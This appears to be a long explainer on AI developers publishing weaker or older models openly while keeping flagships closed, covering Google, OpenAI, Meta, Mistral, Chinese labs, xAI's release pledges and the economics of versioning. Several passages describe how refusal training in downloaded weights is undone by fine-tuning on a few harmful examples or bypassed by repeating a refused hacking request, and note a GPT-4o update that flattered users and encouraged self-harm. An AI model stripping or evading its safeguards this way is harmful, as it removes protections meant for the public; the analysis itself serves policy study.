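# Releasing smaller or older AI models openly while keeping the best ones closed

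## What it means to open some models and keep others closed

A company that builds a large AI model can publish it, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, or keep it on its own servers and let people send it requests. Many developers publish some models and withhold others, usually the strongest. Such a developer has a split portfolio, and its flagship is the most capable model it has released at a given time. The published models are usually smaller, older or narrower than the flagship, and developers often give that difference as the reason publishing them is safe.

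One argument for releasing models openly is that universities and small firms can study and adapt models that most of them could not afford to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A hospital or law firm can also run a downloaded model on its own computers and keep its data there. The argument against open release is that anyone who has the model can remove its protections, and nobody can take it back.

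### Weights, downloads and interfaces

A developer opens a model by publishing its weights, or keeps it closed by withholding them. A language model is a large network of simple calculations, and the weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the network does well on its examples, and by the end they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights, standard software and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its weights, whatever its licence says about use.

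"Open model" is a broader term than "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Few well-known models meet that standard. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Some licences allow nearly everything, while others forbid certain uses or require a separate agreement from companies above a revenue threshold. Lambert notes that much of this is untested in court. A licence may give the developer grounds to sue, but it does not technically prevent anyone from running a copy.

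People use a closed model through an app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to the model. The model runs on machines the developer controls, and users receive only its answers. The developer can therefore inspect or block any request, or refuse to serve a customer.

There are several levels of access between fully closed and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven in all, from models that outsiders cannot use to releases of weights, data and code with no restriction on use. One middle level is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers retrain a model that stays on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines, an American start-up that sells this service, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it allows more misuse than plain API access but less than publishing the weights, because the provider can still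 monitor use and cut people off. Safety depends most on whether the weights leave the developer's servers.

### Which safeguards survive publication

Developers of closed models use several safeguards, most of them outside the model itself. Separate programs called classifiers screen requests and answers and block some harmful exchanges. Staff monitor traffic for patterns of abuse, check who customers are and ban accounts. If something goes wrong, the developer can patch the model or withdraw it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, and that nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. A developer can publish its filters along with the model, and careful users will run them, but people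 who want to misuse the model can leave them off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both judge this to be trivial.

Downloaded weights keep whatever training has put into them. The main example is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A downloaded copy still declines them, at least at first, but its new owner can change the weights, and AISI describes the refusals as often easy to reverse. Retraining the model on a small number of harmful examples can be enough, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. An attacker can even get the model to write those examples. Sometimes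 the attacker doesn't need to change the model at all. In AISI's tests, one open model occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got through by repeating the request a few times.

Filtering the training data is harder to undo than refusal training, which only hides an ability that a downloader can then uncover. The developer removes dangerous material, such as technical texts bearing on biological weapons, before training begins, so that the model never learns it. Researchers at the University of Oxford, the research group EleutherAI and AISI found that a model trained this way had little to build on when they later tried to teach it the missing knowledge. However, Tse and colleagues point out that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given while running, for instance through a search tool.

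Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to show that a developer loses the ability to withdraw a model once it releases the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluation then showed that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies of a model, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it and pass it on. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but users don't have to adopt it.

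A developer can release a closed model later but cannot take back an open one, a point that Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also stress in *Beyond the Binary*. Much of the appeal of opening only models that look well behind the best ones is that it leaves a margin for error in a decision the developer cannot reverse.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional examples, usually far fewer than the original training needed. It can adapt a model to legal drafting or to a language with few speakers, but it can also remove the model's refusals. In adversarial fine-tuning, testers do this deliberately to find out how dangerous a misuser could make the model.

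The skill needed to strip a model's safeguards is less of a barrier than it may seem. Tse and colleagues describe four tiers of user, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources like a developer's own. A team in one of the upper tiers can strip the safeguards once and publish the result, which everyone in the lower tiers can then download.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. It can give a small model abilities that would be hard to acquire from ordinary text. Developers distil their own large models into small ones, and they also train models on the outputs of other developers' models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models in the final phase of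 training its Inkling model.

Because of distillation, a published model may be closely related to a withheld one. An open-weight model is an open sibling of a closed flagship if the two share training data, architecture or a teacher.

### Four ways of being behind

"Behind the flagship" can mean at least four things.

A model can be smaller, meaning it has fewer parameters (for most purposes, another word for weights). Many current models have two parameter counts because they use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network works on any given word. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, reports that Thinking Machines' Inkling has 975 billion parameters in total and 41 billion active at a time, while Inkling-Small has 276 billion and 12 billion. The total largely determines how much memory a user needs, and the active count largely determines how much computation each word takes.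 A "small" model in such a family can still be far too big for a laptop.

Calling an open model "older" usually means that the developer first offered it as a closed product and published the weights later, in a time-lagged release. Its age counts from the first launch. A developer can also release a new model openly on the day it is finished.

The openly released model can be less capable in the sense that it scores lower on tests of, say, reasoning or programming. The gap can be measured in points on a given day, or as the time between the first closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the leading open-weight model was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Any such figure depends on the tests used, and a model can be far behind in one subject and almost level in another.

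Lastly, a model can be narrower in scope. It may handle only code, be unable to process images or sound, or have gaps where the developer filtered its training data. A specialised model may still match or beat the flagship in its own field.

These differences often occur together, which makes it easy to treat them as one. An invented company with four models shows how they separate.

| Model | First released | Parameters (billions) | General test | Programming test |
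|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 1 | March 2025 | 400 | 52 | 45 |
| Heron Code | June 2026 | 60 | 40 | 76 |
| Heron 2 Small | September 2026 | 30 | 63 | 58 |
| Heron 2 (flagship) | September 2026 | 900 | 80 | 74 |

Heron 2 Small has less than a tenth of Heron 1's parameters and beats it on both tests. The company had eighteen more months of better data and methods, and it could distil from Heron 2. Heron Code has the lowest general score of the four models but the highest programming score, two points above the flagship.

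Suppose the company now promises to open only models that are safely behind. That promise could mean several similar-sounding things, each of which would release a different set of models. If it means under 100 billion parameters, the company may publish Heron 2 Small and Heron Code but must hold back Heron 1, the weakest of the three at programming. If it means more than a year old, only Heron 1 qualifies. If it means a general score below 60, the company may release Heron 1 and Heron Code but not Heron 2 Small. A rule based on scope would release only Heron Code, the model a hacker would most want.

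Size still matters when comparing models of the same date, though it is misleading when comparing models of different dates. In September 2026, Mozilla compared the best scores available on different hardware and found that the best model that fit on one server scored ten points below the top, while the best that fit on a single graphics processor scored twenty-three points below.

### The safety argument

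Developers rarely set out in full the reasoning that leads from "behind the flagship" to "safe to publish". Written out, it has four premises:

1. The open model is less capable than the flagship.
2. What is less capable is less dangerous.
3. Defenders hold something better.
4. The open model will not become much more dangerous after release.

So releasing the open model is acceptably safe.

Premises 1 and 2 show only that the open model is less dangerous than the flagship. Both models could still be very dangerous, so the argument also needs a reason to think the open model's risk is acceptable.

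According to Premise 3, people who protect computer networks or watch for disease outbreaks can use the closed flagship to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equally good tool without safeguards. AISI calls this interval preparation time and gives it as one reason for measuring how far open models trail closed ones. The premise assumes that defenders can get access to the better model and have time to act on what they find.

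Premise 4 is there because a developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. Tests before release cover only the model as it is then, but other people can later fine-tune it, connect it to new tools or give it more computing time per question. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could turn it into, not by how it behaves as released.

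Premise 2 also appears in policy proposals. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes that a standards body test the most capable models before release, whether open or closed, and exempt models below the frontier. General capability would then determine which models are tested for danger.

A developer's actual argument may differ from this one. Thinking Machines begins its defence of the Inkling release with something like premise 1, that its models are not the most capable at the frontier. It took premise 4 seriously enough to fine-tune versions that comply with harmful requests, and reports that these gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and stayed comparable to existing open models. But instead of premise 3, the company argues that defenders already face downloadable models at or above Inkling's level.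 This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools, and it would apply equally to a company with no flagship model.

How far a model trails its developer's flagship, how much it adds to what people can already download, and whether it is dangerous in itself are separate questions. Heron 2 Small trails its flagship by 17 points on the general test. If another company has published a model that scores 70 and is at least as good at everything that matters, Heron 2 Small adds very little to what people can already download. Whether it is dangerous depends on what someone can do with a model of that ability, which can't be determined from either comparison.

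Each of the four premises could fail while the others hold. The next sections explain how developers came to split their model lines, then examine each premise in turn.

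## How developers came to split their model lines

Google and OpenAI sold closed models first and later released smaller open ones alongside them. Meta and Mistral became known for open models and then began to keep some closed, and some Chinese developers have started to do the same. Safety is one possible reason for the split, but commercial motives would produce much the same pattern.

### Closed developers that opened smaller models

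Google has never published the weights of Gemini, its flagship line. In February 2024 it began publishing those of a separate family, Gemma, starting with models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The current generation, Gemma 4, appeared in April 2026 and now comes in five sizes, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, describes the models as built from the same research and technology as Gemini 3, then its flagship. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) adds that they went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini models.

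Google separates its two lines by size. It builds Gemma for people's own devices, and a compressed copy of the largest Gemma model takes up about 19 gigabytes of memory, which a high-end gaming graphics card can hold. That model, with 31 billion parameters, is still strong. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, it scored 1451 on 19 June 2026, while the top closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 1508. On Arena's Elo scale, that 57-point gap means people would prefer Gemma's answer to Claude's about 42 percent of the time. Every open model ranked above Gemma had at least 744 billion parameters.

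Google has also loosened its terms. It released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows almost any use, including commercial use. Earlier Gemma models came with Google's own licence, which The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* describes as more restrictive, and companies had to work out how its clauses on harmful use applied to them. By August 2026, Gemma models had been downloaded a billion times, according to *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026). *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that in December Google released CellGemma, which is built on Gemma 4 and predicts how cells respond to drugs.

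OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019, then released no open-weight language model for almost six years. In January 2025, days after the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. On 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss in two sizes, about 120 and 20 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI presented the larger one as roughly level with o4-mini, a small closed model it had launched that April. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, it launched GPT-5, its new closed flagship.

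gpt-oss has aged quickly. A chart on Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page from spring 2026 puts the larger gpt-oss model at 1354 on Arena, 97 points below a Gemma model about a quarter of its size. OpenAI still finds it useful, though. In August 2026 the company reported the first results from its own chip, in OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, and used gpt-oss-120b as a test model. An open model suits that purpose because anyone can run it on a competing chip and compare.

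### Open developers that closed their best models

Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked them online about a week later. Llama 2, released that July, was free for commercial use by companies with no more than 700 million monthly users. A year later Meta openly released its flagship, Llama 3.1, which at 405 billion parameters was its largest model. In an essay published the same day, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg explained that Meta could afford this because selling access to models was not its business.

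Meta's policy changed in stages. In April 2025 Meta published two Llama 4 models and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which it did not release. In July 2025, in his note *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg warned of new safety concerns and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

On 12 October 2026 Meta launched Muse Wonder and a larger version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta describes them as its most capable models and offers them through its API and its coding product (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model from the previous series that was originally closed. Although this model is behind the flagship, it is still large, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks it is most likely Muse Spark 1.2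 with extra safety training. Meta had already moved on to version 1.3 when it released the weights.

Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance as reasons for generally not opening the company's most advanced technology, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), which relied on a Bloomberg report. Zuckerberg had recently suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

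Mistral, a French company, has gone back and forth on which models to release openly. It started in September 2023 with a small model under Apache 2.0, then launched Mistral Large as a closed product in February 2024. It published the weights of Large 2 for research use only. In 2025 it kept the mid-sized Medium 3 closed but released its top model, Large 3, under Apache 2.0. Mistral announced Large 4, with about a trillion parameters, in October 2026. Lambert noted at the time that the weights were not yet out, but by December Amazon counted it as an open-weight model.

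### The Chinese developers

Chinese companies have published most of the strongest open models. Lambert counts more than twenty of their models that beat the best Western open model, excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection. But some of these companies now hold models back.

Alibaba kept its largest "Max" models closed in 2025 while openly releasing many smaller Qwen models. In spring 2026 it also withheld Qwen3.5 Omni, which handles sound and images as well as text, and Qwen3.6-Plus. VentureBeat described this as a retreat from open release and contrasted it with Google's new licence for Gemma. In June the highest-ranked open Qwen model on Arena was still from the 3.5 generation.

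Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, split its line differently. It kept GLM-5-Turbo, a faster variant of GLM-5, for its own paid service and continued to release its main models openly, up to GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The closed model is convenient to use, but anyone can download a newer one.

Moonshot releases the weights of its flagship models. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026, then Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version with much more post-training, the stage after a model has learned from ordinary text. According to the launch post on Kimi's website, customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's apps and API from late October, with the weights to follow by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on 5 November and gave the size as 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active. Moonshot held back the weights for less than two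 weeks, so this is technically a time-lagged release, although the delay is too short to make the model old in any useful sense.

### The split in December 2026

Amazon also released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model Amazon has developed itself. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and handles only text. Amazon (2026) compared it with twelve other models, open and closed, but not with its own closed line, Nova.

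The table shows how the arrangements differ. Each distance is between a developer's own open and closed models, and any distance from before December 2026 is dated. Where the terms of the newest open model are unclear, the table gives the licence of an earlier model in the line.

| Developer | Leading open model | Closed line | Licence | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 4, up to 31 billion parameters | Gemini 4 | Apache 2.0 | One generation, and much smaller |
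| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-6 series | Apache 2.0 | Sixteen months; older than GPT-5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder | Meta's own, with a revenue limit | One model series |
| Mistral | Large 4 | Some other models, such as Medium 3 (2025) | Apache 2.0 for Large 3 | None at the top |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters (June) | Qwen3.6-Plus | Apache 2.0 | One version (June) |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5-Turbo | MIT, a permissive licence, for GLM-5 | None; the open model is newer |
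| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | A faster hosted version of the same model | Modified MIT for Kimi K2 | None since early November |
| Amazon | Ergo | Nova | Amazon's own | Missing from Amazon's launch figures |

Test scores give a less crude estimate of Meta's gap than version numbers do. Lambert judged Muse Wonder to be about as strong as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Amazon's comparison includes both Astra and Muse Spark Open. On DeepSWE, a programming test, Astra scored 71.2 and Muse Spark Open scored 56.6. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Astra scored 58.3 and Muse Spark Open scored 5.1. If Muse Wonder really is close to Astra, Meta's open model is moderately behind it on one kind of programming work and very far behind on the other.

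### Why a company would give a model away

Publishers and software firms have long sold several versions of one product. The cheap version brings in customers who would not pay full price, but it must be bad enough that other customers still buy the expensive one. Sometimes the seller spends money to make it worse. In *Damaged Goods* (1996), the economists Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee describe an IBM laser printer that was the same as a more expensive model except for added code that halved its printing speed.

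An open model is a version with a price of zero, and simple arithmetic shows why a company would want it to trail the flagship. Take an invented customer who would get $100 a month of value from the flagship and $60 from the best free model, and who would spend $10 a month on computers to run the free one. The free model leaves this customer $50 better off. The flagship must do at least as well, so the customer will pay at most $50 for it. In general, the highest price is

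flagship's value − free model's value + cost of running the free model.

If the company now publishes a better model, worth $80 to the customer, the most it can charge for the flagship drops to $30. Each dollar of value added to the open model lowers the maximum price of the closed one by a dollar. The company therefore has a commercial reason to keep the open model behind the closed one, even if neither could hurt anyone.

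The last term in the formula helps explain how Moonshot can publish its best model and still sell access to it. Few customers have the machines to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so most will pay someone else to run it. TrustList's *Ergo* page lists even the most compressed copy of Amazon's much smaller model at 626 gigabytes, many times what one graphics card can hold.

A cloud provider can download an open model's weights, sell access, and undercut the developer, since it doesn't have to recover the cost of training. Some developers try to prevent this through their licences. Under Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, a company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement before it builds the model into a product or service. Lambert reports that other prominent open developers have similar thresholds, which they use to get a share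 of the revenue when someone resells access. The threshold is another form of versioning, in which small firms get the model free and large ones have to negotiate.

The Muse licence also requires products that use the model to display "Built with Muse". Meta tried this type of rule with Llama, and in Lambert's experience almost nobody follows it. Users must accept a policy on permitted uses. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so a company can't be sure it may train another model on them. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

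A company may also give a model away because it sells something that people buy alongside it. Economists call two goods complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Amazon rents out computers and makes its own AI chips. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* that Amazon designed Ergo together with Trainium3SR, a system built for running models. Customers can rent the model on Amazon's servers for $1 per million tokens (pieces of words) they send and $3 per million they get back. TechCrunch, quoted by Slashdot, was unsure how easy it would initially be to run Ergo elsewhere. Amazon benefits from free models as long as people run them on its machines. Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry, publishes its Nemotron models and has an even clearer interest in cheap models. Neither company has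 to keep its open models weak to benefit in this way.

Open models also win over the programmers who build on them. When Gemma 4 launched, Google counted more than 100,000 variants that others had made from earlier Gemma models. A programmer who knows Gemma may find it easier to choose Google again when a project outgrows Gemma. A model's country of origin also matters. Lambert finds that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and performance, and Amazon told Mzekandaba's outlet that customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider. Wang wants open development to stay centred in the United States and welcomes Chinese developers using Meta's model.

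The EU's AI Act adds a small incentive by exempting open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the exemption therefore does not cover frontier models. A company can reduce its paperwork by opening a modest model under a permissive licence, as Meta did in August with the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, but not by opening its flagship.

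### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

Companies often give both kinds of reason at once, as Wang did. One way to separate them is to consider how a company acting on each would respond when a rival publishes an equally good model.

In the example above, a rival's free model worth $100 to the customer would cut the most a company could charge for its flagship to $10, which is what the customer would pay to avoid the trouble of running the free model. Keeping the flagship closed would then do little to protect sales. The company would lose little by publishing it to win back some programmers, or it could keep it closed and compete on speed and service.

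Now suppose the company withholds its flagship because the model has crossed an absolute threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the company refuses to publish weights whatever other models are available. The rival's release doesn't change whether the model crosses that threshold, so the company should keep it closed even if it can no longer make money from it.

The test works less well when the safety reason also depends on what other models are available. Once people can download an equally capable model, a company has less reason to withhold its own, whether it was concerned about marginal risk or wanted to give defenders time to prepare. In those cases it matters which skills the rival's model has matched. Customers mostly pay for programming and office work, whereas the worst misuse depends on skills such as hacking or biology. If the rival has caught up only on what customers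 pay for, the commercial reason weakens and the safety reason remains.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to providing a real test. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that, at launch, it ranked above both Muse Wonder and GPT-6 Astra on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its weights were public less than two weeks later. OpenAI had a documented safety reason to keep Astra closed, regardless of what its rivals did. *Path to Astra*, which the company published in September, states that Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was explaining why a closed product needed stronger safeguards, but many such safeguards stop working once a model's weights are public, so the finding is also a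 reason to keep the weights private. Amazon's comparison of 1 December still listed Astra as a closed model.

That is what we would expect from an absolute threshold, but it doesn't rule out the commercial explanation, because the two models were not really equal. Amazon's own tests put Kimi ahead of Astra on DeepSWE, 77.9 to 71.2, but far behind on the company's "Ultra Long Horizon" tasks, 13.1 to 44.9. Customers with long and difficult jobs still had a reason to pay OpenAI. The two models may not have been equal at hacking either. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so a concern about marginal risk could also have remained. A month is also a short time for a company to change its policy.

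The terms of a release can give some indication of motive. The purpose of a revenue threshold must be commercial, since it does nothing to stop criminals and applies to large, visible companies that are among the least likely to use a model for an attack. The extra safety training that Meta gave Muse Spark Open is better evidence of concern about misuse, since it took work and, if Lambert has identified the model correctly, lowered its score on a general index by about a point. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model met the release thresholds in the company's safety framework. This suggests that Meta takes some care over what it publishes, but it doesn't explain why Muse Wonder stays closed.

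Meta's history can't settle that question, because both reasons grew stronger over the same period. Its models became more capable, and it began to sell access to them, which Zuckerberg had said in 2024 was not its business. A better test would come if open rivals matched Muse Wonder at everything customers pay for while Muse Wonder kept a clear lead in hacking or biology. If Meta published the weights then, safety was probably not why it had kept them closed.

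## Promises to open older models, and what became of them

A developer can keep its best model closed and promise to publish it later. OpenAI tried a cautious version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 in four sizes but published only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters. It worried that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion, to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model on 5 November. Meanwhile, OpenAI and outside partners studied how people might misuse the models and how well software could detect their output. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay also offered little protection by then, because in August two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan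 and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the largest model, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

OpenAI called this a staged release. All four models were the same age, so OpenAI released them in order of size, with each smaller model serving as a trial for the next. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, which left it free to stop at any stage.

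### Delays, generations and hopes

In a time-lagged release, a developer publishes a model's weights after first offering the model as a closed product. The developer may promise to do this after a fixed delay, such as twelve months from launch, or to stay "one generation behind" by publishing each model when its successor arrives. If the developer only says it hopes to release the weights, without giving a date or version, it has made no commitment that it could break.

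A fixed delay and a generational rule can produce very different results. Under a rule of staying one version behind, Elon Musk's xAI could have published Grok 2 after about six months, when it launched Grok 3, and Meta could have published Muse Spark 1.2 after 28 days, when it launched version 1.3. The wait also shrinks whenever a developer speeds up, and the developer decides what counts as a new generation. With a fixed delay, outsiders know how long they have to wait and defenders know how long they have to prepare, but a fast developer's open model may be several versions old by the time it appears.

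### Grok

xAI launched its Grok chatbot in November 2023. On 11 March 2024 Musk said the company would open Grok that week, and on 17 March it published the weights of Grok-1 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, about four and a half months after the product's launch. As Geek News Central's *Elon Musk Says xAI Has Open Sourced Grok 2.5* (2025) notes, this was the raw base model. A base model has learned from ordinary text but has not yet had the further training that teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. People who downloaded Grok-1 therefore did not get the chatbot that xAI's customers were using.

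At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said xAI would open each version of Grok once the next was fully out. He expected Grok 3 to be mature within a few months, but "fully out" is a flexible condition. Early in August 2025, he promised the Grok 2 weights for the following week. xAI released them on 23 August, about a week late and 375 days after it first offered the model. By then it had already launched Grok 4. Musk called the released model Grok 2.5 and described it as the company's best of the previous year, though the download page lists it as Grok 2.

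This time, with Grok 2, xAI published the finished model but not the base model. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists the final weights as available, but not the base-model weights or training code. The licence was also more restrictive than Grok-1's. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, research and non-commercial use is free, commercial use must follow xAI's guidelines, and nobody may use the model to develop or train other large AI models.

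In the same post, Musk promised that "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. That meant late February 2026, when Grok 3 would be just over a year old, almost exactly the age at which xAI had published Grok 2. The new promise was easier to check than the generational rule because it specified a version and an approximate date, but it was arguably slower because Grok 3's successor was already on sale. The post did not mention Grok 4.

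It is unclear whether xAI kept this promise. The Western open models that Lambert described in October 2026 as competing with Chinese models came from Meta, Reflection and Mistral. Grok 3's absence is weak evidence either way, because the model was twenty months old by then and might not have been worth mentioning even if anyone could download it.

### Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). Fortune (2026) reported that only selected partners had API access, which made it even more closed than rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open future versions.

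That hope became a promise in August. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 and a coding tool on 5 August (Campbell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent*). Five days later it promised to release that version's weights, and Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that they would come in the next few weeks. Meta released version 1.3 on 2 September. It released version 1.2's weights as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, nine and a half weeks after the promise.

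Meta kept its promise, but later than most people would take "a few weeks" to mean. Muse Spark 1.2 was 71 days old when Meta published it, and the Muse Spark line had by then been closed for 190 days.

Because the weights arrived after version 1.3, many observers suspected that Meta had released a newer model damaged by its safety training. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's engineers, confirms that the model builds on the August release, as Lambert had thought. The post also says that Muse Spark Open has the same base model as version 1.3. The two differ only in the training that Meta added afterwards, so the open model was closer to version 1.3 than its version number suggests. Outsiders can do more of this training themselves, and the post announces software to help them.

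Unlike the August product, the open version also has extra safety training, which Meta added to make up for the loss of its own service's filters. Meta still had those filters when it launched version 1.3. It also held back the mode that reasons longest until it had finished more safety tests, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). Meta can't do this with the open version, because people who run the model on their own machines decide how long it reasons. When the weights came out, Meta had not yet published its full evaluation report on Muse Spark Open.

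The licence also rules out military and critical infrastructure uses, according to Riley (2026) in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Lambert and Riley give conflicting accounts of its revenue limit. Lambert reports $20 million a month, while Riley reports $20 million over twelve months and says the limit applies only to companies that sell the model as a hosted service.

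| Model | First offered as a product | Weights published | Delay | What differed from the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 17 March 2024 | About 4½ months | Base model only |
| Grok 2 | 13 August 2024 | 23 August 2025 | 375 days | No base model; limits on commercial use and on training other models |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026 | About a year, if on time | Unknown |
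| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 71 days | Extra safety training; limits on large companies and some uses |

### What an old model is still worth

By the time xAI published Grok 2, ordinary users had little reason to want it. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* named four Chinese models that already led the field, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2. Grok 2 was also expensive to run. Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* gives the download as about 500 gigabytes and the minimum hardware as eight graphics processors with at least 40 gigabytes of memory each. That minimum provides only 320 gigabytes in total, so the user would have to compress the weights to fit. OpenAI had published gpt-oss-120b eighteen days earlier, under a less restrictive licence, and it runs on a single 80-gigabyte processor. A company might still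 have used Grok 2's outputs to train a smaller model, but Grok 2's licence forbids that if the smaller model is itself a large AI model.

Muse Spark Open was still useful after its ten weeks. In Meta's own tests, reported by Riley, it scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of work tasks, while Thinking Machines' Inkling scored 31.1. On MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can identify the software tools a task needs, it beat every rival Meta listed. It was weaker at programming, scoring 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Kimi K3, which had been out for three months, scored 85. Lambert judged Muse Spark Open good enough for many companies starting to build on open models.

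A model can remain useful to researchers long after better ones appear. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how the smallest GPT-2 model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 small components of the model. GPT-2 was more than three years old and far behind the best models, but it was small enough to analyze in this detail, and anyone could repeat the work. Open weights for old models also help researchers check earlier findings. A developer can withdraw a closed model at any time, and after that nobody outside the company can rerun an experiment on it.

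The research a release supports depends on what the developer publishes. Grok-1 is suited to studying how further training changes a model, because researchers can start from the base model. Grok 2 is better for studying how a product behaved. Muse Spark Open is less reliable for that purpose, at least on questions of safety, because Meta retrained it before release. It may refuse requests that the August product would have answered.

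If a release is delayed by a year, ordinary users can lose most of its benefit, while researchers lose much less. A developer that mainly wants to support research could wait longer than one that wants companies to build on its model.

### What would make a pledge binding

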